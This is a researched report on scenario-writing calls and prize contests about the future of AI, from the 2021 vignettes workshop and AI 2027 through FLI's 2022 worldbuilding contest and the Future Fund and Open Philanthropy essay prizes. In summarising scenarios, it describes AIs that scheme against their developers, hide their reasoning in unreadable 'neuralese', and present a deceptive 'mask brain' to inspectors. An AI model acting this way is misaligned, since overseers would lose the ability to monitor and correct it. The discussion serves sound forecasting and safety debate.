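# Open calls, bounties and contests for rival AI future scenarios

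## What a call for rival scenarios asks for, and how to tell whether it worked

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence, a scenario is a concrete, dated story of how events might unfold, written for readers to examine as well as enjoy. Since 2021 several organisations, some of them offering prize money, have invited outsiders to write scenarios. Where a well-known scenario already exists, the organisers may ask for a rival scenario that starts from the same present but reaches a different future because its assumptions differ. Most of these stories centre on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, or of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it.

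### Scenarios, forecasts and fiction

An ordinary forecast gives the probability that one event will happen by a certain date. A scenario combines dozens of such claims, so it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has written or led two widely read AI scenarios, described scenario writing as a complement to forecasting, not a substitute for it, in Asterisk's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He thinks that writing out a possibility sometimes shows it to be implausible even though it sounded fine in the abstract, or shows that it consists of reasonable steps even though it sounded crazy. He also thinks that people who argue in phrases like "fast versus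 slow takeoff" often talk past each other and would do better to compare two stories side by side.

A scenario differs from fiction mostly in the direction of writing. A novelist tends to start with an ending and arrange events to reach it. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) worked forward instead. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and so on.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works with Kokotajlo, described a problem with this method on a podcast, in AXRP's *50* (2026). If there is a 3% chance each month that something really wild happens, a writer who picks the likeliest event every month will never include anything wild, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is about 67%. So a realistic scenario needs some surprises, even though each one is improbable and easy for critics to attack.

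### The 2021 vignettes workshop

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop that was in effect an early, small version of the later calls. In *Vignettes workshop*, an announcement hosted by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to spend 25 and 26 June online writing "plausible future histories of the world". He organised the event with Katja Grace, after a trial day some months before. Participants would write a short scenario, or vignette, read each other's, criticise the implausible parts, revise and repeat. One of the sample objections was that the US government would surely do something at that point. The vignettes did not need literary merit, and anyone who did not want to write could come just to criticise. The announcement mentioned no prize.

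With the *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), AI Impacts wanted to check that abstract views about AI, especially extinction stories and safety proposals, had at least one plausible concrete version. It also wanted to fill out the range of scenarios to reduce bias in thinking about the future. Authors were to keep revising until complaints about realism died down. By October 2021 the group had run two small workshops.

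Its best-known product predicted a good deal correctly. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted training runs costing $100 million, American restrictions on chip exports to China (he put them in 2024, and they came in 2022) and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would split liberals and conservatives onto separate technology, and an end to the chip shortage, neither of which happened. He told Asterisk that he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to understand themselves once his story had reached the year in which it mattered. Every call for scenarios relies on some version of the claim that writing the story raises questions the writer did not have before. One author's memory of his own work is weak evidence for this, but the later calls provide more.

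The post stopped at 2026. Kokotajlo then joined OpenAI, which limited what he could say in public, and left in 2024. He founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, to write the sequel.

### AI 2027

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding in early 2027, shortly after China steals an earlier model. This leads to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing AI research, which runs from a superhuman coder in March to superintelligence in December. In the autumn OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government people has to choose between slowing down and pressing on, with a Chinese rival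 two months behind. In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, humans lose any real chance of control around the end of the year, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, the new AI does what its makers intended, and humans stay in charge. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes this second ending as "utopia (sort of)".

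The scenario is predictive, meaning that it describes what its authors think will happen. They warned readers not to mistake the slowdown ending for a prescriptive scenario, which would describe what they think should happen. That ending partly breaks the rule about writing forwards, because the team set out to find a hopeful finish. Lifland told AXRP that they first tried to write a version where the world pauses AI development for much longer than a few months, in case making AI safe takes that long, but could not write one that seemed realistic. Writing a realistic version of that longer pause seems to me the most natural opening for an outsider.

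 A believable account of a long pause would have told the authors something they had tried and failed to work out for themselves.

### The most likely year and the middle year

The title caused trouble, because many readers took 2027 for the date by which the authors expected AGI. It was their modal year, the single most likely one. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can fall a good deal later. Take an invented forecaster with these beliefs:

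| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48%, spread thinly over many years | |

This forecaster's mode is 2027 and their median is 2029. They can call 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still think there is a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year.

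When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, both later than the scenario's 2027 date, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it readable, admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the date partly because changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Several newspapers later compared the old mode, 2027, with new medians, which made the forecasters' change of mind look bigger than it was.

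Their views have since moved in both directions. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved back to the end of 2030. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for automated coding moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the summer, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. A scenario in which the same events happen three years later is therefore hardly a rival, because half the team may well agree with it.

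### Why one vivid scenario invites others

A story has no good way to show how likely its events are. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* points out that nobody can gracefully write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Readers also can't easily tell which details matter to the plot and which are there only because the story needed some detail. For instance, *AI 2027* gives its AI a specific set of goals, but Lifland recalls that the team thought that set was perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

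A vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is, because people tend to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, and an author who has spent a year on one future is as prone to it as any reader. Planners face the related problem of anchoring, in which a first estimate becomes the basis for all the later ones. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that anchoring is more likely when planners work from a single scenario.

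One remedy is to publish several scenarios at once. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting narratives. The AI Futures Project wrote one detailed story and gave it two endings, partly to avoid looking overconfident. It asked readers to branch off wherever they thought the story first went wrong, and promised some prize money. One team's scenarios can vary only what that team already regards as uncertain. Outsiders who answer an open call might challenge an assumption that nobody on the team had thought to question, which is the main reason to run one.

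### Cruxes, and a test for new ones

A crux is a specific question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger dispute. LessWrong's *Double Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One believes there are crocodiles in it, the other believes there are none, and either would switch sides if persuaded otherwise. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, built an exercise around finding shared cruxes like this one. CFAR counts finding one as progress even before anyone settles it, because both sides now agree on what evidence would change their minds.

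A call for rival scenarios needs an explicit test of success, because the organisers' own reactions are hard for outsiders to check. Lifland, for example, told AXRP that the alternative scenarios people submitted "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". This report counts an entry as surfacing a new crux if it names an assumption that the original authors had not treated as decisive, if changing that assumption changes the outcome, and if someone on the other side agrees that it matters.

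Many sensible entries would fail because they would expose no new disagreement. In *AI 2027*, the AIs stop reasoning in written English and switch to "neuralese", streams of numbers that humans cannot read. A rival scenario might have them keep to English, so the researchers spot the AIs' treachery early and everyone lives. That changes the outcome, and the *AI 2027* authors would agree that the assumption matters, but they had already written that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" in such a world. The rival might still be well worth reading.

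A harder case came up in Lifland's interview. The host, Daniel Filan, raised an earlier guest's argument about a world with many AIs that want different things and trade with each other. In that argument, from Guive Assadi, each AI expects better ones to make it obsolete one day, as it has made humans obsolete. If it kills the humans and takes their property, it sets a precedent that its own successors might follow, so it has a reason to leave human property rights alone. The argument plainly changes the scenario's ending, and Lifland said he had not been thinking about a future with that many AIs. He then asked why the AIs would always expect better successors, given that intelligence has limits. Filan replied that reaching those limits might take ages, but granted that Lifland's picture made more sense if everything happened at once. Lifland called slower takeoffs plausible. I would count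 this exchange as a near miss, because what looked like a new crux led back, at least in part, to the speed of takeoff, on which the team had already published a forecast.

The test is strict and depends on the original authors replying. If they never answer an entry, its crux remains unconfirmed, which doesn't mean it is wrong. The test also doesn't measure whether a call produced a wider range of futures to think with, which is what AI Impacts wanted in 2021. A call can do that well without exposing any new disagreement. Numerical measures of how much a crux matters also exist, but they need probabilities from both sides, which a story alone doesn't provide.

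### Contests, bounties and invitations

Organisers have used three kinds of call, and the choice affects what they can expect to receive. In a ranked contest, judges compare the entries and pay the best ones. Somebody wins even if every entry is weak, and entrants have a reason to write what they think the judges will like. A bounty is a standing offer to pay a set sum to anyone whose work meets a stated standard. The organiser may pay nobody, or may pay many people for work that only just meets the standard. An unpaid invitation, like the 2021 workshop, costs almost nothing and mostly attracts people who already wanted to write or argue.

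The form of the call also affects whether entrants have someone to disagree with. If a bounty or invitation is attached to a published scenario, the scenario's authors have committed to a view in writing and can say whether an entry has found something they missed. A contest with no starting scenario has only a premise and judges, so an entrant may identify a decisive assumption and never hear from anyone who holds the opposite view.

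## The Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest

Six months after the vignettes workshop, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a much bigger call for scenarios, this time with prize money. FLI, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, invited people anywhere in the world to describe a good future with AGI. It accepted entries from 1 January to 15 April 2022.

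Worldbuilding, which the institute borrowed from novelists and film studios, means constructing a coherent, detailed imaginary world, usually as the setting for a story. Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, explained it using *Star Wars* in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the rules. In the *Star Wars* world, faster-than-light travel is easy and AI is apparently hard, because the robots are only about as clever as people. Viewers absorb these rules and would be surprised to see something from *Star Trek*. Aguirre wanted entrants to imagine our own world about two decades on, just as coherently and in as much detail, and to make it a place where they would like to live.

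### Seven fixed facts and four pieces of work

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page lists the ground rules, the facts about the future that entrants could not change:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is moving fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China keep up a steady but uneasy balance of power.
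- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- Nobody has fought a major war, and the world has escaped any other global disaster.
- Life is not dystopian, and people have good reason for hope.

Anna Yelizarova, the other organiser on the podcast, said they chose 2045 because most people alive in 2022 could expect to see it, which makes it easier to imagine than a remote future. Aguirre said they kept the geopolitics familiar so that entrants would concentrate on AI. He admitted that this caused some tension, since AGI ought to change almost everything but the rules kept a good deal the same. He said part of the entrants' job was to explain how both could be true.

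Entries had to be plausible and internally consistent but did not have to describe the most probable future, so they were not predictive scenarios. They weren't quite prescriptive either, because an entrant could describe a pleasant world without recommending every step toward it.

Each entry had four parts. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one data point for every year, for example an invention, a treaty and a 25% rise in GDP. Judges would mark down anyone who covered fewer than 23 years and disqualify anyone who covered fewer than 10. The second was two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045. The third was answers to 14 questions, and the fourth was a piece of art, music or video made for the contest.

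The first three questions for entrants, in the Future of Life Institute's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, were how AGI had stayed safe and controlled "at least so far", whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest, and how the world had avoided an AI arms race. Others covered how equally the world shared its wealth, how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% lived, which human rights had got better or worse protection, and how people found fulfilment. Answers had to stay under 250 words, except the one about where national decision-making power lay in the US, the EU and China, which could run to 500. Entrants therefore had about half a page to explain how humanity kept control of AGI, the hardest problem in the exercise. The eventual winner found this limit so tight that he published a long appendix with the technical details and his doubts.

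The artwork requirement annoyed some people who read the announcement. Several said they could write but not draw, and one planned to type prompts into an image generator until it produced something decent. Someone else thought the requirement made sense if the institute hoped to reach people who don't read much fiction.

### What the organisers hoped to get

FLI gave four reasons for running the contest. It wanted people to think more positively about the future, and it wanted ideas for its own policy work. It also hoped to find collaborators outside its usual circle and to improve how it talked about risk.

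According to the launch post, a very vivid picture of a danger can make people react to its mere possibility, however unlikely, and turn against a technology altogether. Communicators usually try to balance a warning with something positive, but telling people they can do a lot to reduce a risk gives them no reason to accept any risk at all. To accept some risk, they need to know what they might gain, and the institute thought nobody had described the gains from AGI in much detail.

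Aguirre had a precedent for using worldbuilding to produce policy ideas. At FLI's 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit, some 40 or 50 people did worldbuilding exercises under similar rules. They came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does. Aguirre said that this led to two published papers, and doubted that he would have thought along those lines otherwise. He also gave a smaller example of how concrete detail helps. If a character gets into a self-driving car after a few drinks, the writer has to decide who owns the car and whether it is spying on the passenger. Kokotajlo made much the same claim about his own 2021 scenario, but Aguirre's evidence is a little better because it includes two published papers as well as his own recollection.

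Aguirre also gave the example of parents, who rightly imagine every terrible thing that could happen to their children but would be bad parents if they imagined nothing else. Yelizarova thought hopeful worlds were harder to write than grim ones, because a detailed good future has to include solutions to unsolved problems.

### The money, the judges and the entrants

The contest page advertised a purse of up to $100,000, and the launch post put it at more than $100,000. The prizes themselves add up to less:

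| Prize | Number | Sum for a solo entrant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Judges' discretion | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $10,000 |

That makes $70,000 at most. The difference probably comes from a bonus for teams, which Aguirre justified by saying that people would have more fun and do better work together. A team of five got double the listed prize, so each member received two-fifths of what a solo winner would have. If teams of five had won everything, the institute would have paid $140,000. The first prize went to somebody working alone, so the institute probably paid less.

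FLI counts 144 teams, made up of 352 people from 44 countries. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, rounds this to about 150 submissions. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, wrote of "hundreds of applications", and may have been counting people instead of teams.

The judges spent a month cutting the 144 entries to 20 finalists, without public input, and the institute then put the finalists online. For another month, anyone could read them, vote, and comment on how realistic each world seemed and how much they would enjoy living there. The judges used these comments when they ranked the finalists. There were 18 ranked prizes, so nearly every finalist would win one. FLI announced the results around the end of June, about two weeks late.

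The winner, Mako Yass, lives in Auckland, has a background in programming and analytic philosophy, and calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023). In that podcast series, Guillaume Riesen interviewed the makers of eight winning worlds. One of the two second prizes went to Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. The other went to seven researchers in Cambridge for their world "Core Central". Henry Shevlin and Beba Cibralic came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; Jessica Bland, Lara Mani, Clarissa Rios Rojas and Catherine Richards came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; and John Burden belonged to both.

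Several of the Cambridge seven had thought about entering separately until Mani, who studies how to communicate about global catastrophes, brought them together. They wrote their own parts and then tried to make them fit together. Shevlin told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that this made the world more realistic, because it was a bit like adding random events to a simulation. If he is right, writing as a team partly solves the problem Lifland described of scenarios with no surprises, because team members can surprise each other.

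FLI had hoped to find people outside its network, and the top prizewinners were a little disappointing in that respect. The Cambridge team included professional researchers on existential risk. Michael Vassar, who led a team that won a third prize, had been president of the Singularity Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on dangers from AI. Wagner was active on the forum where FLI had announced the contest. Before the judges ranked the finalists, he posted his four favourites there, including his own entry. Those four won the first prize, both second prizes and one of the third prizes. It looks as if the judges and the people who already worried about AGI had very similar tastes. Teams from Kenya and the University of Bristol, both among the eight in the podcast, were further from FLI's network.

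### Five winning worlds

In Yass's *To Light*, AGI arrives suddenly. Yass assumed that machine-learning systems will at some point become agents with their own strategies, and that people will get no second chance if they build the first one wrong. In the scenario, researchers save the world by learning to decode how an AI stores its knowledge, so that they can query that knowledge without going through the part of the AI that talks to people. They might ask how many humans it expects to exist in a thousand years if it gets unmonitored internet access. Yass called this test "demoncatting", from "demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory". An alarming answer frightens governments into forming a global alliance, which builds a safe AGI. The alliance ends national rivalry over AI, and everybody receives an equal share of humanity's future resources. Human and AI control then merge, because Yass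 thought an AI that had people's interests at heart would hand control straight back.

The AGI in *Core Central* comes from brain-simulation research, after some early scares with runaway systems. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), which calls the same world "Meraki", describes a giant supercomputer under Antarctica that directs a hierarchy of continental, regional and specialised AIs. Most people deal only with friendly "avatars" who work as teachers, doctors or diplomats. A new UN agency, staffed by thousands of humans and by parts of the AI itself, checks that the system takes many cultures' values into account and stays aligned, meaning it keeps trying to do what people want. Burden and Shevlin said on the podcast that the agency could only keep a safe AI safe, so somebody would have to get the alignment right first. By 2043 every government has built the system into its administration,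 and as the timeline ends countries are about to vote on merging into one.

*Peace Through Prophecy*, by Wagner's team, begins with a Chinese campaign in 2024 to automate local administration. It goes so well that other countries copy it and compete to have the best institutions. The US Congress stops passing laws directly and instead sets a weighted index of goals such as life expectancy and social trust. Traders in prediction markets bet on whether a proposed law would raise the index. In 2038 Chinese and American military AIs misread each other's manoeuvres and, for about a day, convince both countries that an invasion has begun. Two years later the powers sign the Delhi Accords, which merge the leading AI projects into one international effort and restrict research outside it. By 2045 slightly superhuman AGIs exist under strict limits, and nation states survive alongside self-governing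 charter cities that experiment with new laws.

*Hall of Mirrors*, by Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, describes a world with a single AGI, Siren, which DeepMind keeps in quarantine. High computing costs and political quarrels over funding have slowed everybody else down, and narrower AI tools are so good that most people can't tell them from AGI and don't ask for more. Siren composes music, and even its listeners have to go through screening and follow-up checks. Western governments have been hollowed out. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, the host, Riesen, said that in this world's America only Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart can still organise anything on a large scale. China's government works rather well. People live in separate media bubbles with no shared reality, and the Taliban run a luxury war-themed amusement park. Vassar said on the podcast that most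 people in this world nevertheless lead calm lives.

Conrad Whitaker and Tracey Kamande represented the Kenyan team behind *Digital Nations* on an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine A World* (2023). In their world, the current approach to AI stalls, and AGI comes from "digital people", programs whose structure imitates the human brain and whom humans bring up rather like children. Control is spread among many digital people instead of resting with one system. They are safe partly by nature, since they may dislike improving themselves or have a limit on how fast they can think. Digital nations, which are not tied to any territory, replace today's political divisions. The podcast presents the idea as a hope for poorer countries threatened by climate change.

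### Where the winners contradict each other

These are all meant to be good futures, but some would be disasters by the standards of others. The Cambridge team put its AGI into every government and thought it did good there. Vassar's team kept its AGI away from the world, because giving it more than the tiniest influence "would be allowing the world to end almost immediately". If Vassar is right about what an AGI does when people let it out, the Cambridge team's future, *Core Central*, would end in human extinction.

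They disagree just as sharply about how many AGIs a safe world can hold. One of the Cambridge pair argued for a single system, because two very capable agents with slightly different goals might fight, even if both meant well, with humans caught between them. The Kenyan team, by contrast, filled its world with digital people. They also disagree about speed. Yass thought science fiction writers were far too confident that AI would arrive gradually, and suggested that AGI might arrive about four years after self-driving cars. *Hall of Mirrors* and *Digital Nations* both depend on AI progress stalling or staying slow for decades.

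The fate of the nation state depends on a different argument, about whether governments can cooperate. Yass thought a bad enough fright would make them cooperate. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, the fright works only because years of reform have already made governments more competent. After watching governments deal with COVID-19, Wagner doubted that today's governments would react sensibly even to a clear warning. Vassar expected voters to trust their governments even less after the pandemic, so in his story governments never recover.

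*Hall of Mirrors* also stretches the ground rules considerably. They asked for a balance between the US, the EU and China, but in this scenario Western governments barely function and China can make nearly everything the whole world needs, which hardly seems balanced. The judges still gave it a third prize, which suggests that they cared more about a coherent world than about strict adherence to the rules.

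Nobody had to settle these disputes, because the contest had no stage at which entrants could answer each other and the podcast interviewed each team separately. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's podcast series, *Imagine A World*, says that FLI does not endorse any one idea, so FLI had no position of its own that an entry could overturn. Vassar's team, for instance, assumed that good narrow AI would remove most of the demand for AGI. That assumption plainly changes the outcome, and it would have been a promising candidate for a new crux if someone who expected the opposite had replied.

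### Rules that assumed survival

FLI did get a proper argument under the launch post, but it was about the rules. Many people who work on AI safety think that AGI might kill everyone or permanently take power away from humans. The rules barred entries with either outcome, though entrants could explain how humanity had survived.

One commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by changes that would make the world unrecognisable. The commenter argued that no story could be both plausible and within the rules, because a world five years after AGI would no longer have a balance of power between the US, the EU and China. Another commenter, Czynski, called the contest "lying to the public" and urged people to break the rules and write something believable.

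Another commenter, whom others called Rohin, replied with some arithmetic. On one common definition of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years before it doubles in two. That first doubling requires growth of about 9% a year, since 1.09^8 is roughly 2, which is already about twice the usual rate. If growth reaches 9% halfway through the eight years, four years of that doubling remain, and the two-year doubling must then finish before anything faster begins, so at least six years pass before the really explosive growth. If "AGI" means the AI that exists when growth reaches 9%, then AGI can exist for five years in a world that still looks fairly normal.

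This answers the complaint about dates only for people who think a slow takeoff is possible and accept a fairly modest definition of AGI. It is a weaker defence of the other rules. Czynski replied that even growth at that pace would upset world politics, which seems likely.

One of the organisers also replied, saying they had wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting" and had tried to change one thing at a time. The organiser pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20% chance to a takeoff of more than 60 months. That makes the premise possible but unlikely, and the contest also assumed safe AGI, no major wars and a stable balance of power, which lowers the odds further. The organiser described the contest as the first step in a larger programme that would try other sets of assumptions, some of them more radical.

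The most useful criticism came from a commenter whom others addressed as "kokotajlod", evidently the Daniel Kokotajlo who later led *AI 2027*. He accepted stories with happy endings, but said a good future depends partly on things nobody can control, such as how fast AI takes off, how hard alignment is, and whether small accidents give a warning before a big one. He worried that writers who needed a happy ending would "fiddle with the knobs" until all of these were favourable. He compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID-19. Writers would have imagined a less contagious, less deadly virus, and governments that copied their plans would have locked down hard enough to hurt everybody but not to stop the disease.

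A rough check against the winning worlds supports this prediction well. *Hall of Mirrors* and *Digital Nations* both slow AGI down, one by making it expensive and the other by making it dislike self-improvement. In *Core Central*, the AI's brain-based design lets researchers work out what it intends, which the team admitted nobody yet knew how to do. The top three worlds each include a scare that people survive and learn from: an AI's alarming forecast, runaway systems, and a war that almost started. *To Light* is the exception on speed, since Yass kept the sudden arrival that most worries people like Kokotajlo, but he needed luck elsewhere. He admits in his appendix that an AI expecting an inspection might build a harmless-looking "mask brain" for researchers to read and hide its real aims in a smaller one, and he did not know how to prevent this.

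After reaching the final, Wagner returned to the thread and admitted that his story made the spread of prediction markets look effortless. He thought it was unlikely and would take a lot of people a lot of work, and he hoped the story would encourage some of them to do it.

### "Extremely contrived"

Michael Vassar, one of the prize-winners, made the bluntest remark about the rules. In a clip that opens the *Hall of Mirrors* episode, he calls it "extremely contrived" that AGI should arrive even at his story's pace while people handle it cautiously enough to have "more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival". The full exchange comes about 35 minutes in, when Riesen asks him whether the things that hold AGI back in his story would slow it down in reality.

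Taken alone, those phrases make Vassar sound more pessimistic than he was. In the same clip, he guesses that humanity will survive because AGI will take much longer to arrive than it does in his story. The rules required AGI by 2040, so he had to write a world in which it came early and people coped, though he did not believe they would. Riesen, by contrast, introduced *Hall of Mirrors* as having perhaps the slowest and most restricted AI of all the winners. Even so, Vassar put the chance that its social system would collapse well before 2045 at more than 70%, and perhaps more than 80%.

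He also said he had tried to avoid any assumption with less than about a 10% chance of being true. But three independent assumptions at 10% each have only a 0.1% chance of all being true.

The organisers had not asked for likely worlds, so they would not have seen it as a failure that a prize went to a world its own creator found contrived. They thought films and books already supplied plenty of catastrophes, and that good futures thought through in detail were missing. One defender of the contest argued that if AGI had a 70% chance of ending in disaster and a 30% chance of going well, a story set in the 30% would not be dishonest, and people who wanted to get there would need some idea of what it looked like. The same person agreed that the story would start to mislead if the chance of going well were only 0.001%.

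That is a fair defence of publishing hopeful scenarios. It is a weaker defence of drawing policy from them, which FLI also wanted to do, because a policy that works in the lucky 30% might do nothing, or do harm, in the rest. Kokotajlo suggested telling entrants that judges would mark them down for convenient background facts, though not for very ambitious plans, and giving the same warning to anyone who meant to learn from the results. An organiser agreed that worlds that succeed through people's choices were more interesting than those that succeed through luck, and promised to think about changing the rules. The institute kept the constraints, but on 21 January it added a note to the announcement explaining that they were there to make entrants work out how to avoid wars and catastrophes as AGI arrived.

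The rules left more room than the critics first thought. Kokotajlo asked whether he could write a world in which AGI held all the real power and the US, the EU and China mattered only because humans had asked it to keep them important. A defender with no connection to FLI told him that this was the kind of work the contest wanted, and an organiser endorsed most of that reply. So entrants could dispute who ended up in charge, provided that life was good. They could also leave threats unresolved, since the story had to go well only until 2045. Of these five worlds, Vassar's has the clearest suggestion that humanity might still lose. He said that it was unstable as long as Siren existed, and that sooner or later it would need a more permanent solution than keeping Siren locked up.

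Yass told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he entered because he had seen people explain why nobody could meet the rules, and he thought they had a good point but noticed some holes in it. Before he started, he saw no answer to the problem of rival countries racing each other and could only hope that companies would behave well. He found a possible answer in the demoncatting alliance. Vassar said the contest helped him make some of his ideas more concrete, but his basic view of where the world was heading had not changed much in years.

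FLI followed the contest with the podcast in 2023, supported a competition for television pilots set in hopeful futures, and has run other creative contests since. The gap it complained about seems to have been real. After looking at the other entries, Wagner was surprised by how many were gloomy, full of sinister corporations and climate disaster, even though the contest offered prizes for hopeful futures. Hardly any of the gloom concerned alignment, and he suspected that many entrants did not know it was a hard problem.

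## Contests that paid for arguments instead of stories, 2022 to 2023

On 23 September 2022, less than three months after FLI announced the winners of its worldbuilding contest, the Future Fund published its own probabilities about AI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change them. The fund, a charitable grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, wanted analysis and did not require a story. Its published probabilities gave entrants a position to argue against, which FLI's contest had not done.

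### The price of changing a funder's mind

Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, said that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He suspected that the fund was wrong in at least one of three ways. AI might be "a misguided sideshow", it might deserve even more attention, or the fund might be worrying about the wrong parts of it. He then gave his own probabilities, which he described as fair betting odds and not the output of a detailed model:

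| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it destroys humanity or most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The fund defined AGI, roughly, as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or anything else that changed the world as much.

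Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim, and a 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. To lower the estimate to 10%, or 1 to 9, an entrant had to offer evidence 2.25 times as likely if AGI was not coming by 2043 as if it was. Raising it to 45% took evidence about 3.3 times as likely if AGI was coming by then as if it was not, and raising it to 75% took a factor of 12. Sceptics could therefore win the same money with somewhat weaker evidence, and the same is true of the 15% estimate.

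Entrants could also win without changing the fund's probability estimates. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions and $200,000 for the standard critique of its position. It also promised at least six smaller prizes, of $50,000 or $15,000, for the most useful remaining work.

Beckstead saw that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit that it was a mistake. He therefore planned a second panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting shorter-term events. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would choose the panelists, who would read some of the most popular or most recommended entries. If they thought the fund had wrongly denied someone one of the two largest prizes, it would pay that person at least $200,000, with a limit of one person per question.

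### A probability is not a crux

One commenter on the announcement had started to write a case that the risk was high, but complained, "I don't know what your cruxes are." The commenter reasoned that Beckstead had probably read most of the same arguments already, so the disagreement was likely to come from some other belief. The reply pointed to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which splits the risk into premises and gives a probability for each, and suggested arguing that some of those probabilities should be different.

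That helped with one of the three questions. On the other two, a would-be entrant knew the fund's conclusion but not which premise mattered most. Another commenter pointed out that outside academics had already reviewed several of the reports the fund relied on, some of them very critically. The economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". The commenter wanted the fund to explain why such reviews had not changed its view before it asked experts to write more. Others thought the reviews were less critical than that, and that someone could write better ones.

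The fund also said it would not read every entry and would rely partly on recommendations from people it trusted. A critic replied that about half the winners of a recent contest elsewhere had attracted almost no attention from forum readers, and had won only because the organisers read everything. Selective reading is a serious problem for a contest that hopes to hear from strangers.

FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note, in a personal capacity, saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The largest attempt to pay for arguments that changed probability estimates therefore produced no result, and nobody found out whether the prices were right. The *AI 2027* team later tried the idea with $250.

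### A smaller contest with less exact rules

In November, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), another large funder of work on AI risk, promised a new competition so that people would not waste the work they had already done (Schukraft, 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Anything first published since the day of the Future Fund's announcement could enter.

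Open Philanthropy launched the contest in March 2023, with a deadline of 31 May and $225,000 for six essays. It dropped the Future Fund's thresholds but kept two of the fund's questions almost unchanged. The first asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and the second asked how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control was if AGI arrived by 2070. Judges gave two-thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs about timing or danger, and one-third to whether it clarified the concepts. An essay could also count as useful if it identified a crux that showed what to research next, even if it changed nobody's probability estimates.

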